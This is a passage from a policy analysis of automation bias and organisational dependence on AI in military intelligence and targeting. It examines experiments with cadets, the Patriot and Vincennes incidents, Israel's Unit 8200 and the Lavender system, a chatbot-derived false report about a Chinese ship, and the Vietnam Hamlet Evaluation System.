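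Participants changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. How often they changed them in response to an AI depended on their background in AI, measured by an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. In the statistical model, the probability of changing an answer was 20 per cent for people with the least background, rose to a peak of 25 per cent, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand. If the pattern holds for officers, a short introduction to AI could make some of them more willing to follow its advice.

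The curve shows how much people relied on the AI, but relying on it was the right choice whenever its advice was correct. For participants who did poorly during practice, Horowitz and Kahn also looked at cases in which the AI's advice turned a wrong answer into a right one or the reverse. The share of these changes that were for the better rose from around 50 per cent among people with little AI background to nearly 70 per cent among those with the most.

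Whether people changed their answers more often for a human or an AI adviser depended on how well tested the adviser was. They did so most often for the human when the adviser had been extensively tested, but more often for the AI when the adviser was still in training. People also relied less on the AI if they had done well in practice. Those with no correct practice answers changed more than 25 per cent of their answers after AI advice, compared with 18 per cent for those with a perfect score.

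### West Point cadets

The earlier survey asked members of the public, who do not choose military targets, to identify aircraft from the taper of their wings, the shape of their wing tips and their tails. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

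Only the five easier rounds counted towards the measures of error, because in the harder ones the picture hid a feature and nobody could verify the answer.

| Measure | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Answers changed after any advice | 23% | 14% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of the rounds analysed | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Followed wrong AI advice when the AI was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
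| Classified as rejecting right AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the civilians to make an error by following the AI's advice. The adjusted estimates are more useful because they cover only rounds in which the AI was wrong and account for differences in age, sex, practice score, AI background and attitudes to AI. By these estimates, wrong advice misled a cadet about one time in twelve. Kahn and colleagues also give lower switching rates, 11.6 per cent for civilians and 6.5 per cent for cadets, which do not match their summary tables. In both sets of rates, the cadets changed their answers roughly 40 per cent less often than the civilians.

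Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice, but the counts do not support this well. They say they analysed rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but the totals look too large for that. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions, about 524 rounds would have included AI advice of any kind. The analysis has 516. It therefore seems to include rounds in which a cadet identified the aircraft correctly, saw that the AI agreed, and kept the answer. Counting those rounds as rejections would inflate the figure for algorithm aversion, perhaps greatly, so the 44 per cent figure is not a reliable sign that cadets distrust machines.

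The lower rate of automation bias is better supported, but it may not come from military education. In the practice rounds, civilians were right 52 per cent of the time on a two-choice question, which is close to guessing. Someone who is guessing has good reason to accept advice from an extensively tested adviser, even if it turns out to be wrong, so some of the automation bias measured among civilians may have been sensible delegation. The adjustment for practice scores should deal with this, but five rounds are a rough measure of skill. Someone who guesses every time has a 19 per cent chance of getting at least four right.

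The samples also differed in when they were surveyed. The civilians took part in 2022 and the cadets in May 2025, when far more people had used AI chatbots. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising an aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology. That is true of the first answer, but three years of experience with AI could well change how people react to its advice. The civilians also came from nine countries, while the cadets came from one academy, where fewer than half of those invited completed the survey. Kahn and colleagues accept that they cannot prove that training caused the difference.

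The cadets did not follow the AI significantly more than the human analyst. They changed 8.5 per cent of their answers when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in training. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, since a tested system deserves more confidence than an untested one. In this experiment, though, the description had no connection with whether the advice was right. Relying on such descriptions would serve an officer well only if suppliers and test centres described their systems accurately and did not exaggerate.

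Most cadets resisted bad advice, but virtually all of the pilots accepted a false fire warning, even though they were experienced professionals. The consequences of delay may explain part of the difference, since a pilot who ignores a real fire could lose the aircraft. Experience with the system may explain more, because pilots work with warning systems that are nearly always right, whereas the cadets were new to the system advising them. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. If the same holds for military users, the cadets' caution might fade after a year with software that rarely failed, and improvements in military AI would make the remaining errors harder to catch.

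The experiment covered only errors of commission, because participants always gave their own answer before they saw any advice. That order probably helped them, because an analyst who sees the yellow box first has no independent answer to defend. Kahn and colleagues also note that officers in the middle and later stages of their careers might be more or less prone to these errors than cadets.

### Patriot and Vincennes

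The US Army's Patriot air defence system shows how hard it is to diagnose automation bias outside a laboratory. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) recounts three friendly-fire incidents involving the system during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado and killed both crew members. Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot destroyed the battery. About a week after that, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

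*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) treats the case as automation bias that the Army had built into its procedures. Official guidance made automatic engagement the default mode, training consisted of rote drills, and crews had learned to trust a system with a strong reputation from the 1991 Gulf War. In some of the incidents, the system was in a semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed an attack on an aircraft that the software had misidentified, which has the form of an error of commission.

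The situation in 2003 also made the Patriot system's alarms less trustworthy than its crews had reason to expect. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, Patriot batteries might have had to counter nine ballistic missile attacks in the first 30 days, while allied aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. If, for illustration, the software recognised all nine attacks and mistook one sortie in 1,000 for a missile, it would raise nine true alarms and 41 false ones. More than four in five alarms would be false, even though the software classified 99.9 per cent of sorties correctly.

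But the crews may not have been able to do better. Ding reports that the crew that shot down the Tornado had about one minute to decide. Exercises had already shown that the Patriot had trouble telling friend from foe, but its developers had not fixed this. Testers had also found that the software could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, but operators' training did not cover this. With so little time and information, even experienced operators would have struggled to override the system. Breaking Defense notes that the F/A-18 was shot down after the Army had introduced measures to put people firmly in control. Much of the over-reliance came from decisions others had made years earlier about software and procedures.

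The USS *Vincennes* case seems at first to show officers trusting a machine too little. When the cruiser shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in July 1988, its Aegis combat system held accurate data on the airliner. The plane was flying slowly and climbing in a civilian corridor. The crew concluded that it was approaching at the speed of a fighter and descending to attack, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita read the case as a crew under extreme stress overriding a machine that was right, and use it to show that people trained to put human judgement first can also fail.

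Ding's account makes the crew's error look less like a rejection of the machine. The Aegis display did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Operators had to subtract altitude readings taken at different moments, in their heads or on paper, during a battle with Iranian speedboats. Matt Jaffe, an engineer who worked on the system in the 1970s, had argued unsuccessfully for adding such an indicator.

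Aegis may also have given the airliner a new identification number and matched its old one, 4474, to an American aircraft landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman, according to a reconstruction by Captain Kristen Ann Dotterway. When the *Vincennes* crew asked about 4474, they would have received correct data about the wrong plane, one that really was descending. If so, the crew believed the machine when they should have questioned it. Other explanations are possible, including that someone mistook the shrinking distance to the airliner for a falling altitude.

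So *Vincennes* may be a case of algorithm aversion, misplaced trust or a bad display, and the evidence does not settle which. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that defense officials announced changes to the displays and psychological testing for operators, so they evidently thought the equipment played some part. Both cases are weaker evidence for the second premise than they first appear, because they show that a crew can fail with a machine's advice available, but not that trust in the machine caused the failure.

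### Judgements that nobody can check on the spot

In all the experiments, participants had some way to catch the machine's mistakes. The students could check the gauges, the pilots other signs of fire, and the cadets the wings and tail. The staff in the island case has no such check on the forecast that the neighbour's leaders will concede after six weeks of strikes. That forecast resembles the hard rounds of the aircraft task, which the West Point analysis left out because nobody could verify the answer.

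Existing results suggest two opposite predictions about how officers would treat such a forecast. They might rely on it more because they can judge it only by its presentation. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser with a reassuring description, and a probability of 80 per cent with several paragraphs of reasons is also reassuring. Officers might instead rely on it less. Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which people became more wary of algorithms as the stakes rose, and in their own experiment people who had done well during practice relied less on the AI. A general who has studied the neighbour's leaders for 20 years might dismiss the forecast at once, even if it was better than his own.

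It would also be hard to tell whether an officer was wrong to follow or dismiss the forecast, because nobody knows how accurately a given system predicts when governments will concede. Researchers could get around this by using past crises. They would remove the names and dates from the files, ask serving officers what the government in question did next, show them a language model's written forecast, and record whether they changed their minds. Because the outcomes are known, the researchers could measure the accuracy of both the officers and the model, and see whether the officers gave the model too much or too little weight. The cockpit and aircraft experiments cannot be used to answer that question, because the advice in them consisted of short prompts and labels about things that people could see.

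## When a military organisation depends on its machines

An armed force is organisationally dependent on a system when it has reshaped its staff, skills and habits of dissent around that system, and no one remains to notice the system's errors. A careful officer can resist a machine's bad advice only if someone in the organisation can tell that it is bad. An analyst who doubts a translation, for example, needs a colleague who speaks the language, and that colleague needs a commander who will listen. Training may reduce automation bias, which is a fault in one person's judgement, but organisational dependence can prevent even a staff of sceptics from correcting errors, because they have nobody to ask and no way to make themselves heard.

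A military organisation depends on its software when nobody on its staff would notice the software's errors. A staff that uses software for every map is not dependent on it if some of its people would still spot a misplaced bridge. Inspectors could test for dependence by planting a known error in the software's output and seeing whether anyone reports it. Armed forces rarely publish such results, so most of the public evidence comes from journalists. They have described two cases in some detail: an Israeli intelligence unit before the Hamas attack of October 2023, and a false American report about a Chinese ship in 2026.

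### Three routes to dependence

An armed force can become dependent on its machines by replacing its specialists. In the invented case of the disputed island, suppose the intelligence branch employs 20 linguists who know the neighbour's language. It buys translation software, keeps four linguists and hires 16 engineers. The branch now translates many more intercepted calls, and most of the translations are right. Then the neighbour's officers start using "harvest" to mean a withdrawal. The engineers can measure how many calls the software translates, but they may not notice that January is the wrong time for a harvest and that the word may be code.

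The specialists who stay may also lose some of their skill. Defense One (2026) quotes a warning that AI can discourage experienced analysts from using the intuition that helps them identify rare exceptions. It also cites research from Wharton, an American business school, in which people who used language models spent less and less time checking the results and followed the model even when they knew it was wrong. The researchers call this "cognitive surrender". They studied how people behave when they have a model to consult. The research doesn't show that years of use make analysts worse at working without one, so a lasting loss of skill is plausible but unproven.

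A military organisation can also misread an adversary when its staff pass a machine's guess up the chain of command without identifying it as one. Suppose software analyses radio traffic and estimates a 60 per cent probability that a general in a neighbouring country favours withdrawal. An analyst writes that "indications suggest" he does. The officer who compiles the daily summary shortens this to "the general favours withdrawal", and the minister who reads it sees neither the probability nor any sign that software produced the judgement.

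Missing labels also lead people to count the same evidence twice. Suppose a commander thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the general favours withdrawal, and that a report like this one is four times as likely to appear if he does as if he does not. One report should raise the commander's estimate to 80 per cent, and two independent reports should raise it to 94 per cent. If the second report only repeats the first one's software output, the estimate should stay at 80 per cent, but a commander who cannot see where the reports came from will arrive at 94.

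Speed is the third route. Katrina Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards, and that the ability to cross-check was quietly eroding. An officer with an objection has to find the original material, ring a specialist and wait for an answer. Officers will learn not to ask if the strike always goes ahead before the answer arrives.

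Armies lost specialists, dropped caveats and rushed decisions long before they had AI, so these faults count against AI only where it makes them worse.

### Unit 8200 before 7 October

Unit 8200, the signals intelligence division of the Israel Defense Forces (IDF), intercepts calls and messages. It failed to warn of the attack on 7 October 2023, when Hamas, the armed group that ruled Gaza, broke through the border and killed about 1,200 people. Fourteen months into the war that followed, The Washington Post investigated the unit's use of AI, interviewing more than a dozen people familiar with the systems, many of whom spoke anonymously.

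One person said that by the day of the attack, 60 per cent of the unit's employees worked in engineering and technology, twice as many as a decade earlier. Three people said the unit had cut Arabic specialists, removed several leaders it considered resistant to AI, and disbanded some groups that did not work on data mining. Yossi Sariel, who took command in February 2021, had written a book arguing that such technologies could within five years replace 80 per cent of the intelligence analysts who specialise in foreign languages. The cuts to Arabic specialists are better evidence of dependence than the share of engineers, since a growing unit can hire engineers without losing anyone. But the Post gives no figure for the cuts.

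The software had trouble with colloquial Arabic. An internal audit found that some language systems failed to understand key slang words and phrases, according to two former senior military leaders. Another source said that Hamas operatives often used *batikh*, or watermelon, to mean a bomb, and that the software could not tell a coded conversation from one about fruit. The source added that a unit collecting a thousand conversations a day would not want to review every mention of watermelon. Human listeners would have struggled with that volume too, although someone who had followed the same speakers for years might have known which of them were using code. The audit is also evidence against complete dependence on the software, because someone still knew enough slang to find the mistakes.

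An analyst could click through to the information behind a prediction, but senior commanders were not told whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or a human source. "Everything was treated as the same," one former senior official told the Post, adding that even the person who prepared a report may not have known the difference.

The most serious allegation is that the emphasis on technology eroded Unit 8200's "culture of warning", in which low-level analysts could bypass their immediate bosses and brief top commanders directly. Two former senior military leaders made this allegation and said the change was a significant reason for the surprise. They gave the example of an experienced analyst who had uncovered Hamas's plans for breaking through the border but could not get a meeting with the unit's top commanders in time.

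These people know the unit well, but they were speaking after a disaster, and opponents of a reorganisation have a reason to blame it when something goes wrong. Some former commanders had worried about a "religious attitude toward AI" while Sariel was in charge. Sariel declined to comment.

### A belief that needed no software

The rival explanation is that senior officers held a fixed belief about Hamas and dismissed the human warnings they did receive. They thought Hamas was deterred, wanted to keep governing Gaza, and could not mount a large invasion. *The New York Times* reported in November 2023 that Israeli officials had obtained Hamas's battle plan more than a year before the attack and judged it beyond the group's abilities. In July 2023 an analyst in Unit 8200 warned that a Hamas training exercise closely matched the plan, but a colonel in the division responsible for Gaza dismissed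 the warning.

On this account, Israel had the right document, and an analyst understood it and told an officer with some authority, who did not believe her. Israeli intelligence had made a similar mistake without algorithms in 1973, when its leaders were so sure Egypt would not attack that they explained away the preparations for war.

How much the lost culture of warning mattered depends on whether anything could have changed the commanders' minds. Suppose each analyst who gets through to a commander has a one in five chance of persuading him, independently of the others. The chance that at least one succeeds would be 67 per cent with five analysts and 36 per cent with two. Cutting specialists and closing their route to the top would then do great damage. But if the commander would reject every warning, the chance is zero however many analysts reach him.

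The two explanations may also have reinforced each other. Blaise Misztal, a policy analyst whom the IDF briefed on its AI in 2021, said the Israelis believed their sensors gave them "a very good picture of what was happening inside" Gaza. Commanders who thought they would see an invasion coming could have taken the absence of an alarm as proof that Hamas was deterred, which would have strengthened a belief they had formed without the technology.

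The emphasis on AI may have contributed to the failure, but the evidence does not show that it was the main cause. Several insiders charge that AI changed who worked in the unit and whom commanders heard, and the staffing changes fit that charge. The Post does not report that any algorithm predicted Hamas would stay quiet. To show that the changes were decisive, an inquiry would have to establish that commanders had acted on similar warnings under the old arrangements, or that analysts had seen signs in 2023 that never reached anyone with the power to act. The colonel did receive a warning and dismissed it, which suggests that the changes were not decisive.

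### Gospel and Lavender

After the attack, the IDF bombed Gaza so heavily that its list of targets ran low. It then turned to Habsora, or "the Gospel", which draws on hundreds of predictive algorithms to suggest targets such as tunnels and rockets. One of the programs that fed estimates into Habsora was Lavender, which estimates the likelihood, as a percentage, that a person belongs to an armed group. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts had once produced 50 new targets in Gaza a year and that the machine generated 100 a day.

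Lavender infers whether someone is a militant from their behaviour. The Post's sources said that a person's score could rise if they were in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, often changed their address and phone number, or appeared in Hamas files. Each of these can have an innocent explanation. For example, someone may change address because their home has been bombed, not to avoid surveillance. Once hundreds of thousands of people have fled, a change of address is much weaker evidence of Hamas membership. If nobody adjusts the score for this, more civilians will look like militants just when the army is using the list most.

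Accounts differ on how closely officers checked the results. The IDF requires an officer to sign off on any recommendation from its data-processing systems. It told the Post that its tools had made the human-led process more accurate and "minimised collateral damage". Two people familiar with the work said that the number of pieces of human-derived intelligence required to confirm a Lavender prediction fell from two to one at the start of the war. A soldier said that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without confirming the prediction. Another person said that at times the only confirmation required was that the target was male.

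An example with invented numbers shows why the rule matters. Suppose Lavender flags 1,000 people, of whom 100 belong to no armed group, and each independent check clears 70 per cent of those still wrongly on the list.

| Checks on each person | People wrongly left on the list |
|---|---|
| Two | 9 |
| One | 30 |
| None | 100 |

If both checks rely on the same phone records, the second will catch fewer mistakes than the table suggests. Confirming that a target is male would rule out women but would not catch men who were wrongly identified.

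The official account and the soldiers' accounts can both be true, because an officer can sign a recommendation without examining it. The Post's sources put the time for vetting a target at anywhere from three minutes to five hours. In an eight-hour shift, an analyst could vet 160 targets at three minutes each, but only one at five hours each. The public record does not show how many decisions fell near either end, and it gives no reliable error rate for Lavender, which is needed to measure over-reliance. Still, commanders who remove a check without knowing how many mistakes it catches cannot know whether their trust in the system is warranted.

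One user of a simpler tool saw its flaw at once. To estimate how many civilians remained near about 50 buildings in northern Gaza, analysts counted the mobile phones connecting to a nearby tower and divided by the district's estimated population. If the result was 25 per cent or less, a traffic-light display turned green, and a commander could decide whether to bomb. Suppose 1,000 people normally live in a district and the tower detects 200 phones, so the display shows 20 per cent and turns green. If another 100 people are there without a working phone, many of them children, the true figure is 30 per cent. A soldier in the unit told the Post he was stunned by how crude the method was. He had noticed the error, so the safeguard missing in this case was a procedure that gave his objection weight.

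### The report about a Chinese ship

Officials caught the American military's mistake in the spring of 2026, when a false intelligence report about a Chinese ship nearly led to an armed boarding during the war with Iran. Lillis and Cohen broke the story for CNN on 18 September. The fullest retelling is Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), which gives the following sequence:

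1. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The information came from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii.
2. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts held in government databases, and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme.
3. The analyst used AI again to put the finding into the standard format of an intelligence report, then circulated it.
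4. US forces prepared to intercept the ship. Armed personnel got ready to board, and military aircraft took off.
5. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely. They discovered that the analyst had used AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and they stopped the operation.

All of this comes from anonymous sources, and some parts are better supported than others. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduces the paragraphs in which CNN attributed each claim.

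| Claim | Support in CNN's account |
|---|---|
| The military made plans to intercept the ship | Four sources |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board | Two of the four |
| Military aircraft were in the air | Two sources, one of whom also described the boarding party |
| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One source |

CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, or whether the analyst had used a commercial chatbot or one built for the government. The Pentagon and the Pacific branch did not respond to its questions, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that Central Command did not immediately comment. The number of sources makes it likely that an interception was planned and that AI contributed to the report behind it. The claim that it almost started a war rests on one person's opinion of what China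 would have done.

Three senior Democratic senators asked for inspectors general to investigate the reported failures. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) notes that the senators' statement did not independently establish that the failures occurred. An inspector general with access to the chatbot's log and the original manifest could resolve most of what remains unknown, including whether the analyst had asked a leading question.

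### Why a late check worked

The ship case is good evidence that readers can fail to recognise a machine's guess as one. The familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product (Schuler, 2026, *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*). A commander who reads such a report assumes that someone has weighed the sources. Here, one analyst had put a question to a chatbot and then used AI to write up the answer. Writing it up did more harm than it appears to, because somebody might have asked where a page of chatbot text came from.

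The case is weak evidence that the military had lost the skill to find the error, because once officials looked, they found it in time to call off the boarding. CNN's account does not establish what made them look, and the appropriate remedy depends on the reason. If US forces always re-examine the intelligence before boarding a foreign ship, the safeguard worked as intended, though dangerously late. If they looked only because one officer happened to have doubts, an error in the next report might go undetected.

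A Chinese ship is also likely to get a second look, since a mistake could lead to a confrontation with a nuclear power. An officer approving the 300th target of the day has less reason to check again. CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. Without a count of those errors, or of the correct reports that analysts wrote with AI, nobody can work out how often the checks succeed. The public is also unlikely to hear about mistakes that a colleague corrected within the hour or that nobody discovered.

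Human analysts have made a very similar mistake. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese freighter, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, and an inspection in Saudi Arabia found none. AI may still make such errors more common by letting one person do work that several people used to do. If a linguist, a shipping specialist and an editor each handle a report, each can object to it. An analyst who uses a chatbot for all three jobs saves time but loses those chances to catch a mistake.

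The American military had no common rule to replace them. Schuler relays CNN's finding that different organisations use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying their output. The Pentagon has an office to oversee responsible use of AI, but it had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to Oliverio (2026) in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*. In October 2026, a congressional watchdog reported that Pentagon projects do not always closely follow the department's own AI guidelines, according to Eisner (2026) in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. The oversight office could help set rules for labelling and checking intelligence reports, though it would not read individual reports itself.

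A correct warning helps only if it reaches the people planning a strike. In late February 2026 an American missile hit a school in Iran and killed an estimated 120 children. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing a *Los Angeles Times* report, says investigators found that the military had missed an intelligence analyst's note identifying the building as a school and that its computer systems did not share information properly. The senators' letter cites public reports that an AI targeting platform had relied on outdated map data. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports from its sources that people were at fault, and former military leaders told it that planners would have chosen the nearby military complex in advance. Whichever account is right, hiring more analysts would not have been enough, because one had already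 identified the building as a school.

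## What it means to misread an adversary

The false report about the Chinese ship and the strike on the Iranian school both depended on checkable facts: what was in the ship's hold and what the building was used for. The third premise is that AI-generated analysis is less accurate about what people will do than about facts of that kind. Testing this premise requires a definition of misreading that does not include every failed plan.

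A staff misreads an adversary when it holds a false belief about what that adversary wants, believes or will do. In *War and Misperception*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1988) uses "misperception" more broadly. He includes miscalculated consequences and notes that leaders can misjudge capabilities as well as intentions. Levy (1983), in *Misperception and the Causes of War*, also distinguishes errors about capabilities from errors about intentions.

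In the invented case of the disputed island, the strikes could fail to produce a concession for reasons other than misreading. The staff might be ignorant of the neighbour's capabilities, having counted 40 missile launchers when there were 60, so that the neighbour's leaders hold out because they can still defend their troops. The neighbour might mislead the staff about its intentions by planting forged cabinet minutes that show ministers ready to give up. The staff would then have reasoned correctly from bad evidence, and the remedy would be to check the source. Or the staff might have bad luck, if the leader who had decided to concede died in a car crash. If the staff would still have predicted a concession after six weeks given an accurate count of launchers, genuine documents and ordinary luck, it misread the neighbour. Real cases can mix the causes, because a forgery works best when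 it confirms what the victim already believes.

### Four sources of misreading

Mirror-imaging is the assumption that an adversary reasons as one does and values the same things. Jervis argued in *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968) that people find it hard to see that issues important to them may not be important to others. According to Small Wars Journal's *The Negative and the Print* (2026), Israeli military intelligence reasoned before the war of October 1973 that an Arab attack would almost certainly fail and that Arab leaders could work this out for themselves, so no rational Arab leader would attack. Israeli intelligence was right about the military outcome, but Egypt wanted a limited war that would force Israel to negotiate, not a military victory.

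Software can contain the same mistake. A model of a war needs a number for everything the enemy might gain or lose, and planners who lack evidence may fill in the numbers they would use for themselves. If an officer enters victory as Egypt's only goal, the program will put the chance of an attack near zero, however many simulations it runs.

Planners can also know what an enemy wants and still misjudge how much it will endure to get it. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Thomas Schelling distinguished brute force from coercion, which succeeds only if the victim chooses to comply. An army that lands on the island and captures the garrison uses brute force. Air strikes intended to make the neighbour withdraw its own troops are coercion, and they work only if its leaders expect to suffer more by refusing than by agreeing. According to Mueller's *The Search for the "Breaking Point" in Vietnam* (1980),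 American strategy was based on the assumption that communist forces would reach a limit after enough punishment. Those forces accepted military losses that were, relative to population, virtually unprecedented in modern history. An air staff can calculate the cost of rebuilding a destroyed power station, but that figure does not show how many power stations a government would give up for an island.

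An analyst learns very little from a government's own statements about its resolve. James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), points out that states know more about their own resolve than their opponents do, and have reasons to misrepresent it. A government that would give up the island after a month of bombing has as much reason to announce that it never will as a government that means it. A program trained on such announcements is therefore trained on bluffs and sincere statements alike. Better evidence comes from actions that a bluffing government would consider too risky, such as moving its best troops to the island from another threatened border.

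A third source of misreading is measuring what a staff can count instead of what matters. A staff gets new figures for sorties and destroyed launchers every day but none for a cabinet's confidence. A program can combine only the figures that somebody enters, so a weekly index of progress will tend to leave out that confidence.

The enemy may also adapt to the plan. A forecast based on the neighbour's past border disputes describes how its leaders acted when they were not being bombed. Once the strikes begin, they may arrest ministers who favour talks and tell the public that a withdrawal would dishonour the dead. They may also fear that giving up the island would leave them weaker when the next demand came. Fearon calls this a commitment problem, because the attacker cannot credibly promise to stop at the island. A model that keeps its assumptions about the enemy fixed misses these reactions,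 even if every assumption was right on the first day.

### When strikes raise the value of the stake

Suppose the neighbour's leaders value the island at 100 units and lose 10 units in each week of strikes. The staff assumes the leaders will concede when their total losses equal the island's value, so its model predicts a concession after week 10.

Suppose the strikes also make the island more valuable to the leaders, because every funeral makes a withdrawal harder to justify. If the value rises by *g* units a week, then after *n* weeks the leaders have lost 10*n* units and the island is worth 100 + *gn*. The two are equal when *n* = 100 / (10 − *g*). The concession comes after week 25 if *g* is 6, and after week 100 if *g* is 9. If *g* is 10, it never comes, because the island's value grows as fast as the losses.

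| After week | Total losses | Gap if value stays at 100 | Gap if value rises by 6 a week | Gap if value rises by 10 a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 | 60 | 84 | 100 |
| 8 | 80 | 20 | 68 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 0 (concession) | 60 | 100 |
| 25 | 250 | – | 0 (concession) | 100 |

The gap is the amount by which the island's value still exceeds the losses, and the staff cannot see it. At the end of week 8, the staff sees 80 units of damage and a government that has not conceded, as all three versions predict. If the staff began by thinking the three equally likely, it should still think so. The government's failure to concede by week 10 rules out only the version in which the value stays the same. It takes another 15 weeks before the strike data can distinguish a rise of 6 from a rise of 10.

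Even if week 10 passes without a concession, the staff may not change its mind. An officer can keep the original model by supposing that each week of strikes did 8 units of damage to the leaders instead of 10, which moves the predicted concession to week 13. The staff would then naturally ask for heavier strikes. Suppose it doubles them. If the island's value to the leaders rises by 6 units for every 10 units of damage, they concede after 12.5 weeks of the heavier strikes instead of 25 weeks of the lighter ones. If it rises by 10 for every 10, no amount of bombing will produce a concession. To tell these cases apart, the staff needs evidence of how much the leaders value the island, such as whether ministers who favour talks are gaining or losing influence.

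Another weakness of the staff's model is that it assumes leaders decide whether to concede based on what they have already lost. Conceding will not restore those losses, and in Schelling's account coercion works through the harm still to come. Leaders who think ahead in this way compare the island's value with the losses they expect from further strikes. If they expect 12 more weeks of strikes, they expect to lose 120 and concede at once. If they learn that the attacker has munitions for only eight weeks, they expect to lose 80 and hold out. The forecast could then fail because the model did not include the attacker's stockpile, which the neighbour had judged correctly.

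### Grading the hamlets of South Vietnam

The Hamlet Evaluation System (HES) was an early attempt to summarise the condition of a wartime population by computer. The American mission in Vietnam launched it in January 1967 to measure pacification, the effort to bring the countryside under the South Vietnamese government's control and win the support of the people there. Every month, the American adviser in each district graded every hamlet on a standard form covering Viet Cong attacks and political activity, the hamlet's defences, local government, health, schooling and the economy. Provincial staff reviewed the forms and sent them to Saigon, where a computer compiled them.

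For a field test that the US Army commissioned in 1967, teams of Vietnamese students interviewed 543 villagers and 66 local officials in 106 hamlets (Pool, Fowler and colleagues, 1968, *Hamlet Evaluation System Study*). American analysts turned the answers into grades using the system's own criteria, made a second set from their own reading of the interviews, and compared both sets with the advisers' grades. In the table, a correlation of 1 would mean that two sets of grades rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 would mean that they had no such tendency.

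| Source compared with the advisers | All factors | Security | Development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villagers | 0.07 | Not measured | Not measured |
| Hamlet chiefs | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| Analysts | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.14 |

The advisers' grades bore almost no relation to those based on what villagers said. The two were within one letter grade of each other in 68.9 per cent of hamlets, but chance alone would have produced 66.8 per cent.

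Some of the disagreement came from the test. The interviews with villagers covered only 16 of the form's 35 topics, and the students could not enter the worst-rated hamlets because of the danger. About 82 per cent of the hamlets in the sample were graded B or C, and correlations tend to be low when grades vary so little. Villagers may also have been careful about what they told strangers from Saigon. Even so, the advisers had limited ways to find out what villagers thought. Of the 40 in the study, 22 did not speak Vietnamese. A third had visited fewer than 60 per cent of the hamlets they graded, and three-quarters named as a source the district chief, an official of the government whose progress they were grading.

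Pool and colleagues nevertheless called the system "basically sound" for following trends across districts and the whole country. They stated that they had tested its reliability (whether different observers gave similar grades) but not its validity (whether the grades were true). They had no independent measure of pacification to check the grades against. They also found no evidence that advisers inflated their grades to show progress during their tours, although the advisers were more optimistic about development than the other sources were.

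The advisers agreed with other observers more closely about security than about development. This difference is weak evidence about how well the system captured people's loyalties, so it offers little support for the third premise. Development included clinics and public works, which anyone can see, and Pool and colleagues suggested that the observers lacked a common understanding of the development criteria.

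The system was most likely to miss loyalty. A hamlet might have few attacks because the government controlled it, or because the Viet Cong controlled it and had no need to fight there. The form had a question about Viet Cong political activity, which should have distinguished the two cases, but the answer depended on what the adviser heard. No grade measured whether the communist leaders in Hanoi would keep accepting losses, although the search for a breaking point depended on it.

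The computer did not cause this misreading. Advisers supplied the grades, and American officials had been using statistics to judge the war since the early 1960s. They already believed they could measure progress towards winning over the population, and the computer gave them numbers for it. It also made the weaknesses of the grades harder to see. In a later version, a program combined the answers to 169 questions into a score between 1 and 5, then rounded it to a whole number before printing, so a hamlet that scored 2.49 appeared as a 2 and one that scored 2.51 appeared as a 3. Declassified Air Force histories list hamlet security among the factors planners used to allocate bombing missions each week, so a difference too small for any adviser to notice on the ground might have influenced where bombs fell.

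Averaging the grades reduced random error but hid any bias the advisers shared. An average over 100 hamlets has a tenth of the random error of a single grade if the errors are independent. If every adviser is half a grade too hopeful, the average is still half a grade too high. Pool and colleagues replied that such a bias would not distort the trend, which is correct only while the bias stays constant.

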